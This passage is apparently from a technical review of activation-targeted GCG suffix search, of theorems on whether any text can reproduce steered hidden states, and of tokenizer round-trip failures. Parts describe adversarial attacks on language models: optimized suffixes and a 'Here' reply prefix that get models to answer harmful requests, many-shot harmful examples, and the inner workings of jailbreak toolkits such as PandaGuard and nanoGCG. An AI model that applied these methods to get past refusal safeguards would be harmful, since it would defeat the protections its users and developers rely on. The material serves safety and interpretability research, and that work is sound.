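The loss sums the squared distance to these target states over the four layers and all template positions. Take one layer and one position, and leave aside any effect that an addition at an earlier layer carries over. The target is then the plain prompt's state plus αv. Suppose a suffix changes the plain state by βv + w, where w is a change at right angles to v. The distance for this layer and position is

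(β − α)²‖v‖² + ‖w‖²

The first term measures whether the suffix moves the state far enough towards German, and the second measures every unrelated change. With ‖v‖ = 1 and α = 2, a suffix that moves the state by the full 2v but causes an unrelated change of length 2 has a loss of 4, the same as a suffix that has no effect. The first suffix would probably produce German and the second certainly would not, so a lower loss does not always mean more of the behaviour. Mishra and colleagues found text of the second kind when they looked for the tokens whose states were nearest to a steered prompt's states. Those tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, which gives ordinary, unsteered replies.

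Akar changed only the loss of an existing GCG program, Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, and kept its default settings. The suffix has 20 tokens and starts as a row of x's. Each of the 250 steps tests 512 candidates, each of which replaces the token at one random position with one of the 256 best-ranked tokens for that position. A run therefore tests up to 128,000 strings, about a quarter of the number Skapars and colleagues allowed GCG for recovering a prompt from logits. Each step has 5,120 possible swaps, so any particular swap has roughly a 10% chance of being tested in that step.

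By default, the program discards candidates whose tokens change when it decodes and re-encodes them, so 128,000 is a maximum. It also excludes tokens with characters outside the basic Latin set, so unless Akar changed this default, the search for a German-inducing suffix could not use words such as "für" or "Schlüssel".

### Five results on the same prompts

Akar compared four losses on Gemma-2-2B, using the same 30 prompts, starting string and number of steps for each. A reply counted as German only if a language-detection program labelled it German and the text did not degenerate into repetition.

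| What the search tried to match | German replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed opening for the reply, "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" | 11 of 30 | 36.7% |
| Cosine with the German vector, at one position | 12 of 30 | 40.0% |
| Cosine with the German vector, at all template positions | 16 of 30 | 53.3% |
| Squared distance to the steered states, at all template positions (ActGCG) | 26 of 30 | 86.7% |
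| No search: steering vector added directly | 27 of 30 | 90.0% |

The first row is ordinary GCG. Its loss rewards one particular German sentence, so a string that makes the model answer in German with different words gains little. Akar notes that trying several German phrases might help. The same sentence worked much better on Qwen3-1.7B, where GCG reached 83.3% against ActGCG's 96.7%, so the gap between activation targets and output targets is not always as large as it was on Gemma.

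The cosine rows use the loss of Steering-SSR, which measures only the angle between each state and the vector. Akar lists a strength of 2.0 for this comparison as well. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so if 2.0 was the desired cosine, the loss pushed each state's direction as close to the vector's as the search could get it. A steered state, by contrast, keeps what the plain prompt put there and adds German. A search that only turns the state towards the vector can lose what the prompt contributed, and the model may then produce broken or repetitive replies, which count as failures. Akar does not break down the failures, so this explanation is untested.

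With only 30 prompts, some of these differences could easily be due to chance, such as the four prompts gained by reading the cosine at all template positions instead of one. The increase from 16 to 26 is less likely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 36% to 70% for 16 of 30 and 70% to 95% for 26 of 30. These intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the randomness in how GCG samples candidates.

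At α = 1, Akar repeated the Gemma search with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights, and German replies rose from 53.3% to 70.0%. More precise arithmetic could help the program rank candidates whose losses are nearly equal, but Akar found that a gap of this size lies within the variation between random seeds, and he kept the faster 16-bit format. If the seed alone can shift a result by 17 points, the 13-point gain from reading more positions is not evidence that doing so helps, though the 33-point gain from using the squared distance probably reflects a real improvement.

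The thesis also does not establish how much the four layers contribute. Akar chose them after trying several combinations but reports no comparison between one layer and four. He reports ActGCG's results at α = 2 on two more models, 100% on Llama-3.2-3B and 96.7% on Qwen3-4B. These results all concern one behaviour that is easy to produce and to check. On a second behaviour, the match between suffix and steering vector was weaker.

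### Strength of the steering vector

Akar tried nine values of α between 0.4 and 5 on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B. The success rate was highest at α = 2, which was also the best of four values tested with five different seeds on Gemma. The target is barely German when α is small, and a large α moves it far from the states that ordinary text produces.

His experiments with soft suffixes, in which 20 free vectors replace the 20 tokens, give another reason to prefer 2. He optimized these vectors for 150 steps with Adam on the same loss. They reached lower losses than any token suffix, as expected, because they can take any value.

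| Model | Strength | German replies, token suffix | German replies, soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

At α = 1 the soft suffixes nearly always produced German, so a target of that strength is sufficient if the search matches it closely. The token suffixes did worse at α = 1 and better at α = 2, as we would expect if a token search achieves only part of the requested shift. For example, a search that achieves 60% moves the state by 0.6v when α = 1 and by 1.2v when α = 2, so a stronger target makes up for an incomplete match.

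The same reasoning fits the result in the last row. At α = 2, the soft suffixes on Qwen3-1.7B often led to empty replies, probably because the vector was too strong for the model and the soft suffix matched it too closely. The token suffix matched the target less closely and did better. Akar treats the soft suffixes as an upper bound on what the method can achieve, but they bound only the loss, and a suffix with a lower loss can produce less German. He also describes direct steering as a ceiling, but it is not a strict one. On Gemma, the soft suffix at α = 1 succeeded on 29 of the 30 prompts, against 27 for direct steering at α = 2, though a difference of two prompts could easily be due to chance.

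### Why the soft suffixes did not become text

Akar then replaced each of the 20 vectors with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. The resulting strings produced no German replies, an extreme case of the performance loss from projection that Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to avoid.

*Prompt Waywardness* (2021), a study of how such projected prompts can be interpreted, instead rounds each vector to the token with the highest dot product, which favours embeddings with large norms. The ranked candidate list of Słowikowski and Majewski would not help much here, because ActGCG's readout positions all come after the whole suffix. A program would have to test combinations of tokens instead of one token at a time, and ten candidates for each of the 20 vectors give 10²⁰ strings.

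Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, avoids rounding by asking the model to write out the optimized vectors as text. The model often writes a generic sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant" instead, so in each of 12 rounds SALVE samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts. It scores all 768 candidates on 256 training examples each. The same procedure could turn a soft suffix into text, with the distance to the steered states as the score, though Akar did not try it. This might not work, because a soft suffix fitted to a single prompt may not encode an instruction that the model can put into words.

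### Before the prompt or after it

A prefix can change the hidden states of the prompt, but a suffix cannot, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Akar used a prefix to test a wider target, in which he added the steering vector at the prompt's tokens as well as the template tokens. The table shows German replies from Gemma-2-2B.

| Target for the prefix search | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
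|---|---|---|---|
| Template positions only | 16.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Prompt and template positions | 23.3% | 33.3% | 30.0% |

At α = 2 and 3 the wider target did much worse, probably because the prompt positions dominate its loss. With a 20-token prompt and a five-token template, for example, four fifths of the loss terms come from the prompt, so the search can lower the loss substantially there without changing much at the positions just before the reply. Each position added to the target therefore needs a justification, such as a role in producing the behaviour.

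Even the better prefix result is 20 points below the suffix's 86.7%. The same 20 prefix tokens must act on the template tokens across the whole prompt, whatever question follows. Searching for a prefix also takes more computation, because every candidate changes the states of the whole prompt, which a suffix search can store and reuse.

Suffix length mattered less. Akar tried 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 tokens with five seeds each. Longer suffixes could raise the success rate, but beyond 20 tokens the gain was small and the search took longer.

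Starting the search from readable text made little difference. When Akar replaced the row of x's with "Please answer in German", the success rate stayed the same on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B and fell by one or two prompts on the two Qwen models. GCG swaps tokens but never adds any, so these searches presumably worked with about four tokens instead of 20. The thesis does not report how often the plain instruction succeeds without a search, which would be a useful baseline because a user who wants German replies can ask for them.

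### One suffix for many prompts

Each suffix so far was optimized for a single prompt. Akar also searched for one suffix that works on 20 prompts, summing the loss and its gradient over all of them. Each candidate then takes 20 runs of the model, and a search can take up to 2.56 million runs. He tested the suffix on 30 new prompts and, without further search, on related models. The tests on related models used the 20 training prompts, so their results are slightly inflated.

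| Model used for the search | Training prompts | New prompts | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0% | 73.3% | 65.0% on Gemma-1.1-2B, 5.0% on Gemma-2-9B |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60.0% on Qwen3-4B |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% on Llama-3.2-1B |

A shared suffix did about as well on its training prompts as separate suffixes did on theirs. Suffixes transferred better to models of similar or smaller size than to larger ones. The search never used the other models' hidden states, so a suffix that transfers must act through something the models have in common, most likely the meaning of some of its tokens.

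Most of the loss reduction in a universal search came in the first 100 steps. To make better use of the second half, Akar asked a larger model, after step 125, to rewrite the suffix as coherent text of the same length, then continued the search from the rewritten version. With GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, as the rewriter, success on new prompts rose from 73.3% to 96.7% on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, the resulting suffix succeeded on all 30 new prompts, while the suffix found without rewriting had worked on one training prompt in 20. With Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter, success on new prompts was 83.3% on Gemma-2-2B and 100% on Gemma-2-9B.

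The rewriting raised the loss sharply at first, but by the end of the run the loss was about the same as without rewriting. Two suffixes can therefore match one model's activations about equally well but have completely different effects on another model. The distance to the target does not show whether a string works through its meaning or through quirks of Gemma-2-2B.

Rewriting only at the end was less reliable. Suffixes that GPT-5.5 rewrote after the last step succeeded in 70.0% of cases on Gemma-2-2B and 93.3% on Llama-3.2-3B, but those that Llama-3.1-8B rewrote never produced German. Continuing the search for 125 steps after a rewrite thus corrected even a poor one.

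### From the suffix back to a vector

Akar also ran the conversion in reverse. For each of the 30 Gemma prompts, he subtracted the template states without the suffix from those with it to get a vector describing the suffix's effect. He then removed the suffix and added this vector during generation.

| Vector added | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own recovered vector | 50.0% | 63.3% |
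| The average over all 30 prompts | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The average did better, probably because it cancels changes that are specific to one prompt. It did nearly as well as the original steering vector, although Akar tested it on the same prompts he had averaged over. The suffixes therefore seem to move the states in a common direction, which is the purpose of the loss.

The 50.0% success rate is lower than we might expect, because the vector added at α = 1 equals the shift that the suffix itself caused, and the suffixes succeeded on 86.7% of the prompts. Adding the vector at four layers in one run does not reproduce the original states exactly, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the suffix remains in the context, where every token of the reply can attend to it directly. Part of ActGCG's success may then come from the words in the suffix and not from the matched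 activations. Blocking attention from the reply to the suffix tokens could test this.

### How tightly a target fixes the text

Targets differ in how many numbers the search has to match. Each hidden state in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and the model's template has five tokens between the user's text and the reply.

| Target in Gemma-2-2B | Numbers compared |
|---|---|
| One neuron, SAE latent or direction | 1 |
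| Cosine with a vector, four layers, one position | 4 |
| Cosine with a vector, four layers, five positions | 20 |
| One whole hidden state | 2,304 |
| Whole hidden states, four layers, five positions (ActGCG) | 46,080 |

Many strings can match a single target number, which is useful when the researcher wants variety rather than one particular text. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) uses GCG to build pairs of tokens whose internal representations have a chosen cosine similarity. The search starts with two copies of the same token and replaces the second until the similarity falls within a set range, so any token that meets this condition will do. A number can still be hard to reach if only rare tokens affect it, as Cardoso and colleagues found with SAE latents.

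A whole hidden state at one position almost surely belongs to only one string, but in practice methods for reading it recover mostly the subject of the text. Zhao and colleagues applied their trained decoder to a Llama model with three billion parameters and measured word overlap, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The score fell from 0.46 for texts of 16 tokens to 0.30 for 128 tokens and stayed there for 256, though the decoder preserved the topic better than the wording. The best layer to read depended on the model: the middle layers for Mistral-7B, the late layers for Gemma-7B, and a broad range of early and middle layers for Llama-3.2-3B. Four layers chosen for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

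Matching activations at more positions can make the search much easier and the answer unique, but only if those positions belong to the tokens being searched, as they do in the SipIt search of Nikolaou and colleagues. ActGCG matches 20 states in Gemma, more than most ten-token recovery problems do, but none of them can be used to confirm any individual suffix token.

The large number of conditions does not single out one text either. A 20-token string from Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens can carry about 359 bits, far too few to set 46,080 numbers independently. The search therefore ends at some distance from the target, and many strings may lie at about the same distance, as the rewritten suffixes do. The target's detail still helped the search, since ActGCG did better than the cosine losses with 4 and 20 numbers, probably because changing a token affects more of the loss.

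Targets in the model's output leave the search even more freedom. When Hu and colleagues searched for a hidden system prompt, GCG's strings achieved about 47% of the original prompt's loss reduction, but they made the model name the right animal as its favourite only 7% of the time, against 98% for the original prompt and 4% for an empty prompt. Hu and colleagues also tested number sequences from a model they had steered with a vector instead of a prompt. SALVE still found prompts that expressed the trait, but less reliably.

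## Whether any text can produce a steered activation

ActGCG's suffixes made models answer in German, but the activations they produced were still some distance from the steered ones. A better search might get closer, but Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the model's random initial weights, no text produces a steered state exactly. How much this matters depends on whether one needs the exact state, a nearby state or only the same behaviour.

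### Countably many strings

A function is surjective if every point in its target space is the output for some input. Here the inputs are strings and the outputs are hidden states at a chosen layer, so the question is whether every steered state can be produced by some string.

There are finitely many strings up to a model's maximum length. Even without a maximum, one could list all strings in order of length, so they are countable. Text can therefore reach only a countable set of points, which takes up no volume in the space of hidden states. Mishra and colleagues call everything between the points "holes". *GenCtrl* (2026), which applies control theory to generative models, describes the same limitation as a discrete bottleneck.

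A simple case shows why steering lands in a hole. Suppose we add αv at one layer and read the hidden state at that same layer. The earlier layers have not changed, so the steered state of a prompt s is h(s) + αv. Another string s′ reproduces it only if

αv = h(s′) − h(s)

There are only countably many pairs of strings, so there are only countably many differences on the right. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore equals one of them with probability zero.

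### Three theorems

Steering vectors are not random, and researchers usually add them at every position, including in the generated reply. Mishra and colleagues study this setting. Here h̃ᵢ is the steered state at position i of one prompt, and h′ₖ is the ordinary state at position k of another.

- **Random vectors.** If the initial weights and v both come from continuous distributions, then P(h̃ᵢ = h′ₖ) = 0.
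- **Difference-of-means vectors.** Let v be the average state over a set of positive prompts minus the average over a set of negative ones, with at least two prompts in each set. Again P(h̃ᵢ = h′ₖ) = 0.
- **Vectors built to force a match.** Choose v so that h̃ᵢ = h′ₖ. Then P(h̃ᵢ₊₁ = h′ₖ₊₁) = 0.

The second theorem requires two prompts in each set because a single pair can produce a match. If s′ is the only positive prompt and s the only negative one, then v = h(s′) − h(s), and adding v to h(s) gives exactly h(s′). Activation Addition, an early steering method, builds its vector from one such pair. The third theorem limits this result because steering adds the same vector at the next position, where the activations of the two texts would have to differ by exactly v again for the match to continue. The theorem does not cover methods that choose a new vector for each position.

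The proofs extend the argument for injectivity, which shows that a real-analytic function of the weights is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. The function is now

g(θ) = ‖h′ₖ − (hᵢ + v)‖²

where hᵢ is the state at position i just before the addition there. A difference-of-means vector is an average of hidden states, so it is real-analytic in the weights too. It remains to find one setting of the weights with g > 0. For random vectors, setting v to zero reduces g to the function from the injectivity proof.

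For difference-of-means vectors, Mishra and colleagues construct the weights by hand. When i and k differ, they switch off everything except the position vectors Pᵢ and Pₖ. Let a be the share of positive prompts of length k minus the share of negative prompts of that length, and let b be the same difference for length i. Then

g = ‖(1 − a)Pₖ − (1 + b)Pᵢ‖²

This is zero only if every positive prompt has length k and every negative prompt has length i. The proof rules that out by assuming that prompt lengths vary.

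It also assumes that the prompts in a set never all share a token at the same position. This is false for chat models, because the chat template puts the same tokens at the start and end of every prompt, but the proof appears to need only a weaker assumption. In the case where the final tokens matter, a match would require all positive prompts to end in one token and all negative prompts in another, and a shared template prevents this by giving both sets the same ending.

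### Trying to invert steered states

Mishra and colleagues ran the experiments on three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They either subtracted a refusal vector, which makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse, or added an "evil" persona vector, using ten prompts for each.

The first test used SipIt, which recovered every prompt from its ordinary states but failed at the first token on the steered states, for every model and prompt. The paper shows the distances only in plots, where the best token is at a distance of about zero for ordinary states, while steered states stay far from every token. SipIt assumes that the unknown text has the same length as the original prompt, so this test can't rule out a match with a longer text.

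Next they took the tokens with the nearest states, which mostly spelled out the original prompt even with strong steering. Some geometry helps to interpret this. If h is the original token's state and h_w is the state with token w in its place, then w is nearer to h + αv only if

αv · (h_w − h) > ½‖h_w − h‖²

To reach the other token's state, a shift must be long enough and point towards that state. A refusal vector is an average over many whole prompts, so there is little reason to expect it to point in the direction that swapping one word would move the activation. The result is good evidence that such swaps don't imitate steering, but it leaves open whether a long passage of added context could come closer.

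In the third experiment, Mishra and colleagues put 1 to 64 harmful questions with steered answers before the test question, because many such examples can make a model comply. They then measured how far the model's states were from the steered states over the question and the steered answer. In Llama, this distance grew as they added examples. With 32 or 64 examples Llama often stopped refusing, even though its states were further from the steered states. In Qwen and Gemma the distance rose only slightly.

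Whole-state distance can hide a movement in the steering direction, because dozens of examples change the state in many ways unrelated to refusal. Projecting the change onto v would separate that movement from the other changes. The examples were also not chosen to reduce the distance, so the experiment doesn't show how close an optimized text could get.

In smaller tests, Mishra and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimizer. Its instructions quoted the start of the steered reply, but the model still refused. They also tuned prefixes of 1 to 15 soft tokens, which did not reproduce the steered replies, although Akar's soft suffixes did induce German. The theorems do not cover soft tokens, so the soft prefixes' failure is stronger evidence about the optimization or the behaviour than about reachability.

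The clearest example came from asking Llama to copy a steered reply included in the prompt. It copied the reply word for word, but the hidden states at those words still differed from the steered ones.

### How much exact equality demands

If a random vector of length 10⁻⁹ is added to the ordinary state of a prompt, the theorem for random vectors implies that no text produces the result exactly. But Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt tolerates small enough errors, so it would still recover the prompt. The model's reply would almost certainly stay the same too. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish this harmless change from adding a vector that switches off refusal.

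Exact equality can fail even without steering, because running a prompt in a batch gives slightly different states from running it alone. Mishra and colleagues therefore couldn't require equality in their SipIt runs. They accepted a token if its distance to the target state was about ten times smaller than the next best token's. They also tested a model with 4-bit weights, which the theorems do not cover, and found similar results.

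It is more useful to ask whether some text produces a state within a distance ε of the steered one, and how small ε has to be. Mishra and colleagues leave this to future work. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) offers one way to choose a threshold. It measures distances for the states of ordinary prompts and takes their 95th percentile. A steered state whose distance is below that value counts as in-distribution, even if no text produces it.

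The effect on behaviour depends on how the later layers respond to the remaining difference between the text's activation and the steered one. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that ordinary activations sit in separate basins, that later layers pull slightly perturbed activations back, and that steering works by moving an activation into another basin. If so, a text would only need to produce an activation in the same basin as the steered one to have the same effect on behaviour.

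*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related reason to doubt that the exact state matters. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the hidden state into a change in the next-token scores. If u is a vector with Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv

so steering with v and with v + u has the same effect on the output, to first order. The paper argues that large models have many such vectors u. A string that misses the steered state by such a vector would then be nearly as good as an exact match, at least for small shifts.

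Text can reach many targets when they are outputs instead of activations. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) took 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and searched for prompts that would make a model predict the true next token of each passage. Prompts of at most ten tokens succeeded more than 97% of the time. This target is easier to reach than a steered reply because it is a single token and usually a plausible one.

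### Two behaviours, two kinds of target

ActGCG reproduced the German behaviour without an exact match, but its target is less demanding than that of Mishra and colleagues, who steer at every position. Akar steers only at the template tokens. A suffix cannot affect the prompt before it, so if his target were also steered at every position, the activation at each prompt position would differ from the target by the full length of αv, whatever the suffix.

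Akar also tried to reproduce steering against refusal, the behaviour that Mishra and colleagues studied. He used 22 harmful prompts and scored the replies with a classifier that judged whether they were harmful and a simpler check for common refusal phrases. The table shows his results for Gemma-2-2B at a steering strength of 1.

| Method | Judged harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector added directly | 50.0% | 81.8% |
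| ActGCG suffix | 27.3% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary GCG | 13.6% | 36.4% |

The suffix avoided refusal phrases at least as often as direct steering did, but it led to harmful replies on only six prompts, compared with 11 for steering. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GCG beat ActGCG on both measures. Doubling the search to 500 steps raised ActGCG's harmful replies only from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen.

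Akar saw no strong difference between the losses for German and for refusal, although the suffixes reproduced German much better than refusal. A suffix at a given distance from the target can therefore succeed for one behaviour and partly fail for another. He suggests the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with producing harmful content.

This also affects how to read the success rates of Mishra and colleagues, who count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. After 64 examples, one Llama reply to a request for a hacking program described a social media program to promote a secure network. The reply contains no refusal, but it isn't what the prompt asked for.

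### What a behavioural match leaves open

Mishra and colleagues would probably reply that a prompt can match one behaviour of a steered model without matching its internal state. They acknowledge that prompts may defeat a model's safeguards as effectively as steering does, through a different mechanism. Their concern is that when a researcher steers a model and concludes something about how it computes refusal, the conclusion may hold only for states that ordinary text never causes. Akar's suffixes don't answer this concern, because they not only change the states but also add words that the model can attend to when it generates the reply.

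*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models in-context examples and steering as changes in the language model's belief about which concept applies. Steering shifts the prior belief, and examples add evidence. Mishra and colleagues object that the two lead to different internal states. Both claims can be true, because a model of belief can predict the same behaviour from different internal states.

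*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) works out when the internal updates would agree within a single attention layer. It considers steering that adds a vector r to the values that attention mixes. Let c be attention's original contribution, M the matrix that multiplies r, and p the contribution when a prompt does the work instead. The updates are equal exactly when

Mr = p − c

M, p and c all depend on the incoming hidden state, so a vector r that satisfies the equation at one position will generally not satisfy it at the next. This is the same obstacle as in the theorem about forced matches. Fitting the steering to the prompt can also reduce the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering methods to imitate the activations that a prompt produces, and finds that quite different vectors can come similarly close to them.

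The reply is weaker on safety. A caption in the paper states that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorems do not establish this, because they concern states, not behaviour. The paper's own results include a counterexample. Mishra and colleagues made models begin their replies with the word "Here" and tested them on 572 harmful requests. The table shows the share of replies without a refusal phrase.

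| Model | No attack | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training trains a model to stay safe while someone perturbs its activations. The model in the last row resists the "Here" attack but not steering, so steering overstated what this attack could do. For the ordinary Llama-3-8B, steering indicated the attack's effect fairly accurately. The theorems apply equally to both models, so they can't be used to determine which one a user could manipulate. Testing prompts can help determine this, although one failed attack doesn't show that every prompt would fail.

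## Token sequences that do not survive the tokenizer, and anomalous tokens

A user can type the result of a token search only if decoding its token ids into text and encoding that text again gives the same ids. In the largest count described below, more than half of the strings that GCG produced failed this test. Other tokens, called anomalous tokens, pass this test but hardly occurred in the model's training data, and models respond to them strangely.

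### How the tokenizer joins pieces

*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund, 2023) compares byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method behind GPT-2's vocabulary, to a compression technique. Each step of BPE training merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. To encode a text, GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into words, each with the space before it, and applies the merges inside each word in the order it learned them.

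GPT-2's first merge joined a space and "t", the third joined "h" and "e", and the seventh joined " t" and "he". The text " the" therefore passes through these stages:

" ", "t", "h", "e" → " t", "h", "e" → " t", "he" → " the"

GPT-2's tokenizer encodes " the" as the single token 262, which it forms by merging " t" (token 256) and "he" (token 258). Both pieces are also in the vocabulary, so a search can choose them. Eight different GPT-2 token sequences decode to " the", but the tokenizer produces only one of them.

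Suppose a search over ten tokens ends with " t" and "he", and the neuron it maximizes has an activation of 8 at the tenth token. When the text is typed, the tokenizer merges those two tokens into " the", leaving nine. A program that measures at the tenth position then reads whatever follows the string. If it measures at the string's last token instead, it reads the hidden state of " the", which differs from that of "he" after " t". The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns token strings, so it also applies to two encodings of the same text. The new activation may be close to 8 or far from it, and only running the model again will show which.

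A failed round trip doesn't always change the number of tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has the tokens a, b, c, ab and bc, and ab is merged before bc. The sequence "a", "bc" decodes to "abc", which encodes as "ab", "c". Both sequences have two tokens, so a program has to compare token ids to detect the failure.

### Tokens that no text produces

Some tokens almost never survive decoding and re-encoding, whatever string they appear in. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) surveyed the vocabularies of a wide range of open models and found several kinds of these tokens.

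- **Partial characters.** UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses two bytes for "é". A token that holds only the first byte has no character of its own. The decoder prints a replacement sign, which encodes as different bytes. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in UTF-8 text, yet GPT-2 has a token for each of them.
- **Duplicates.** The Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral tokenizers have a token for every byte as well as tokens for ordinary characters. Two tokens can then decode to the same letter, and the tokenizer always picks the same one.
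- **Configuration errors.** Command R, a model from Cohere, has more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that its tokenizer never produces.

Some tokenizers also cannot represent all text. *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for tokenizers, describes three that lack some byte values because the English text they were trained on didn't contain them. In the code model StarCoder2, one missing byte makes the tokenizer insert the end-of-text token.

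Special tokens, such as the markers that open a user's turn, survive the round trip only in some settings. Developers define these tokens by hand, and the tokens usually bypass the normal splitting of text. The round trip succeeds if the tokenizer turns a typed marker into the special token, as some do. If a service strips or splits typed markers, its users cannot enter the special token.

### The join between prompt and suffix

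A suffix can survive decoding and re-encoding on its own but not once it is placed in a conversation. The code of PandaGuard, a toolkit for testing how well models resist manipulated prompts, shows how this can happen. Its *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg* adds a space and a starting string of x's after the user's request, then encodes the text before the first x separately from the x's.

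With a tokenizer like GPT-2's, the first part ends in a token for a lone space, and the second begins with "x". When someone types the same text, the tokenizer produces the single token " x", so the typed prompt is one token shorter than the one the search scored. The mismatch remains if the search replaces "x" with any other token that begins with a letter. It disappears if the replacement has its own leading space, because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the first of two spaces separate.

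Merges can also occur where the suffix meets the chat template, if the template continues with ordinary text instead of a special token. This matters particularly for a method like ActGCG, which reads its target at the template tokens, because a merge can remove one of the positions it reads.

The tokenization of *$PostalCodesNL*, a token in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also depends on context. Land and Bartolo report that a space before such tokens makes the tokenizer split the text differently.

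### How often candidates fail, and what the filter costs

The toolkit *AdversariaLLM* (2025) encodes the whole conversation at once and compares all the ids. Its developers counted failures over 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts.

| Check | Candidates rejected |
|---|---|
| Suffix encoded alone, as in nanoGCG | 54.7% |
| Whole conversation encoded at once | 56.4% |

About 4% of the candidates that passed the older check were unreachable, and in some cases up to 15% were. The stricter check caught extra candidates in 94% of the runs. Guo and colleagues report a much lower figure, about 2% of tokens changed, but their search started from real sentences and they counted tokens instead of strings. If 2% of tokens changed independently, about a third of 20-token strings would contain a change.

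PandaGuard's code has filtering options with the same names as those in nanoGCG, the Gray Swan AI program that Akar adapted, and works as follows:

1. Ban tokens with non-ASCII or unprintable characters, along with the start, end, padding and unknown-token markers. The code sets their gradient entries to infinity, so they never reach the list of the best replacements.
2. Draw 512 one-token swaps from the lists.
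3. Decode and re-encode each candidate, and keep those whose ids stay the same.
4. Run the remaining candidates through the model.

Strings that fail the round trip count toward the 512 candidates per step, unlike banned tokens. At a rejection rate of 54.7%, about 232 candidates remain, so a run of 250 steps tests about 58,000 strings instead of 128,000. Each step also takes less time because the model processes fewer strings. Akar's runs may have lost a similar share of candidates, though the rate depends on the tokenizer and the string. A program could draw about 1,130 candidates per step to end up with 512, which would require some extra tokenizer work.

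The filter also creates more local optima, and drawing more candidates does not remove them. A swap that fails in a given string fails every time, so the search can't make it until a neighbouring token changes. If a better string is two swaps away and both intermediate strings fail, the search can't reach it one token at a time.

If every candidate fails, PandaGuard's program stops with an error and suggests turning off the filter or choosing another starting string. A comment in the code gives the Llama 3 tokenizer with a bad starting string as an example. Every candidate can fail when the starting string has faults in several places, because one swap repairs at most a few of them. For example, a decoder that deletes spaces before punctuation would turn a row of spaced exclamation marks into a solid row, and every candidate would have that fault.

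The filter also misses some unreachable strings. The code bans only four special tokens by name, so others can pass if the local tokenizer converts typed markers into special tokens, which a hosted service may not do.

Skipping the check can reduce attack success more than applying it does. *AdversariaLLM* used a stricter filter and also fixed misplaced spaces and end-of-turn markers, which together made the same attacks up to 28% more successful on some models. The published comparison doesn't separate the filter's effect from that of the other fixes.

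### When ids are enough

A researcher studying a neuron or an SAE latent usually runs the model locally and can feed it token ids directly, so the activation is real even if no typed text would produce those ids. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the tokenizer never gave the model " t" followed by "he" during training. For the same reason, a fluency penalty discourages many such sequences without a separate filter.

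Prompt recovery also works on token ids. If the hidden states came from typed text, the correct token sequence stays the same when it is decoded and tokenized again, so a complete candidate that changes can be ruled out. This need not hold for prompts of randomly drawn tokens, which some recovery tests use. The theorems of Mishra and colleagues cover all token sequences, including those that typed text can produce.

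Claims about what a user could do need to be tested on typed text, because hosted models normally accept only messages and the service controls how they are combined with the template. Text is also the only way to move a string between models with different tokenizers, as Melamed and colleagues did with their evil twin prompts. A sound test encodes the complete conversation from text, runs the model again and reports the activation from that run.

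### The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

Typed text can still contain tokens that a model never learned to handle. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found a large group of them while building a gradient search for prompts that make GPT-2 produce a chosen output. They optimized continuous vectors and added terms that kept the vectors close to real embeddings. Such a search depends on related tokens lying near each other, so they also clustered the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres.

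Most clusters made sense, but the same few strange strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept turning up as the tokens nearest to the cluster centres. These tokens were rarely members of the clusters whose centres they were nearest to.

A token near the average of all 50,257 embeddings can be closer to a cluster's centre than any of the cluster's own members. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the members can all lie at a distance of about 1 from the centre, each in a different direction, while the centre is only 0.5 from the average. Many of the strange tokens were among those nearest to this average. Rumbelow and Watkins had first suspected, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the shortest embeddings.

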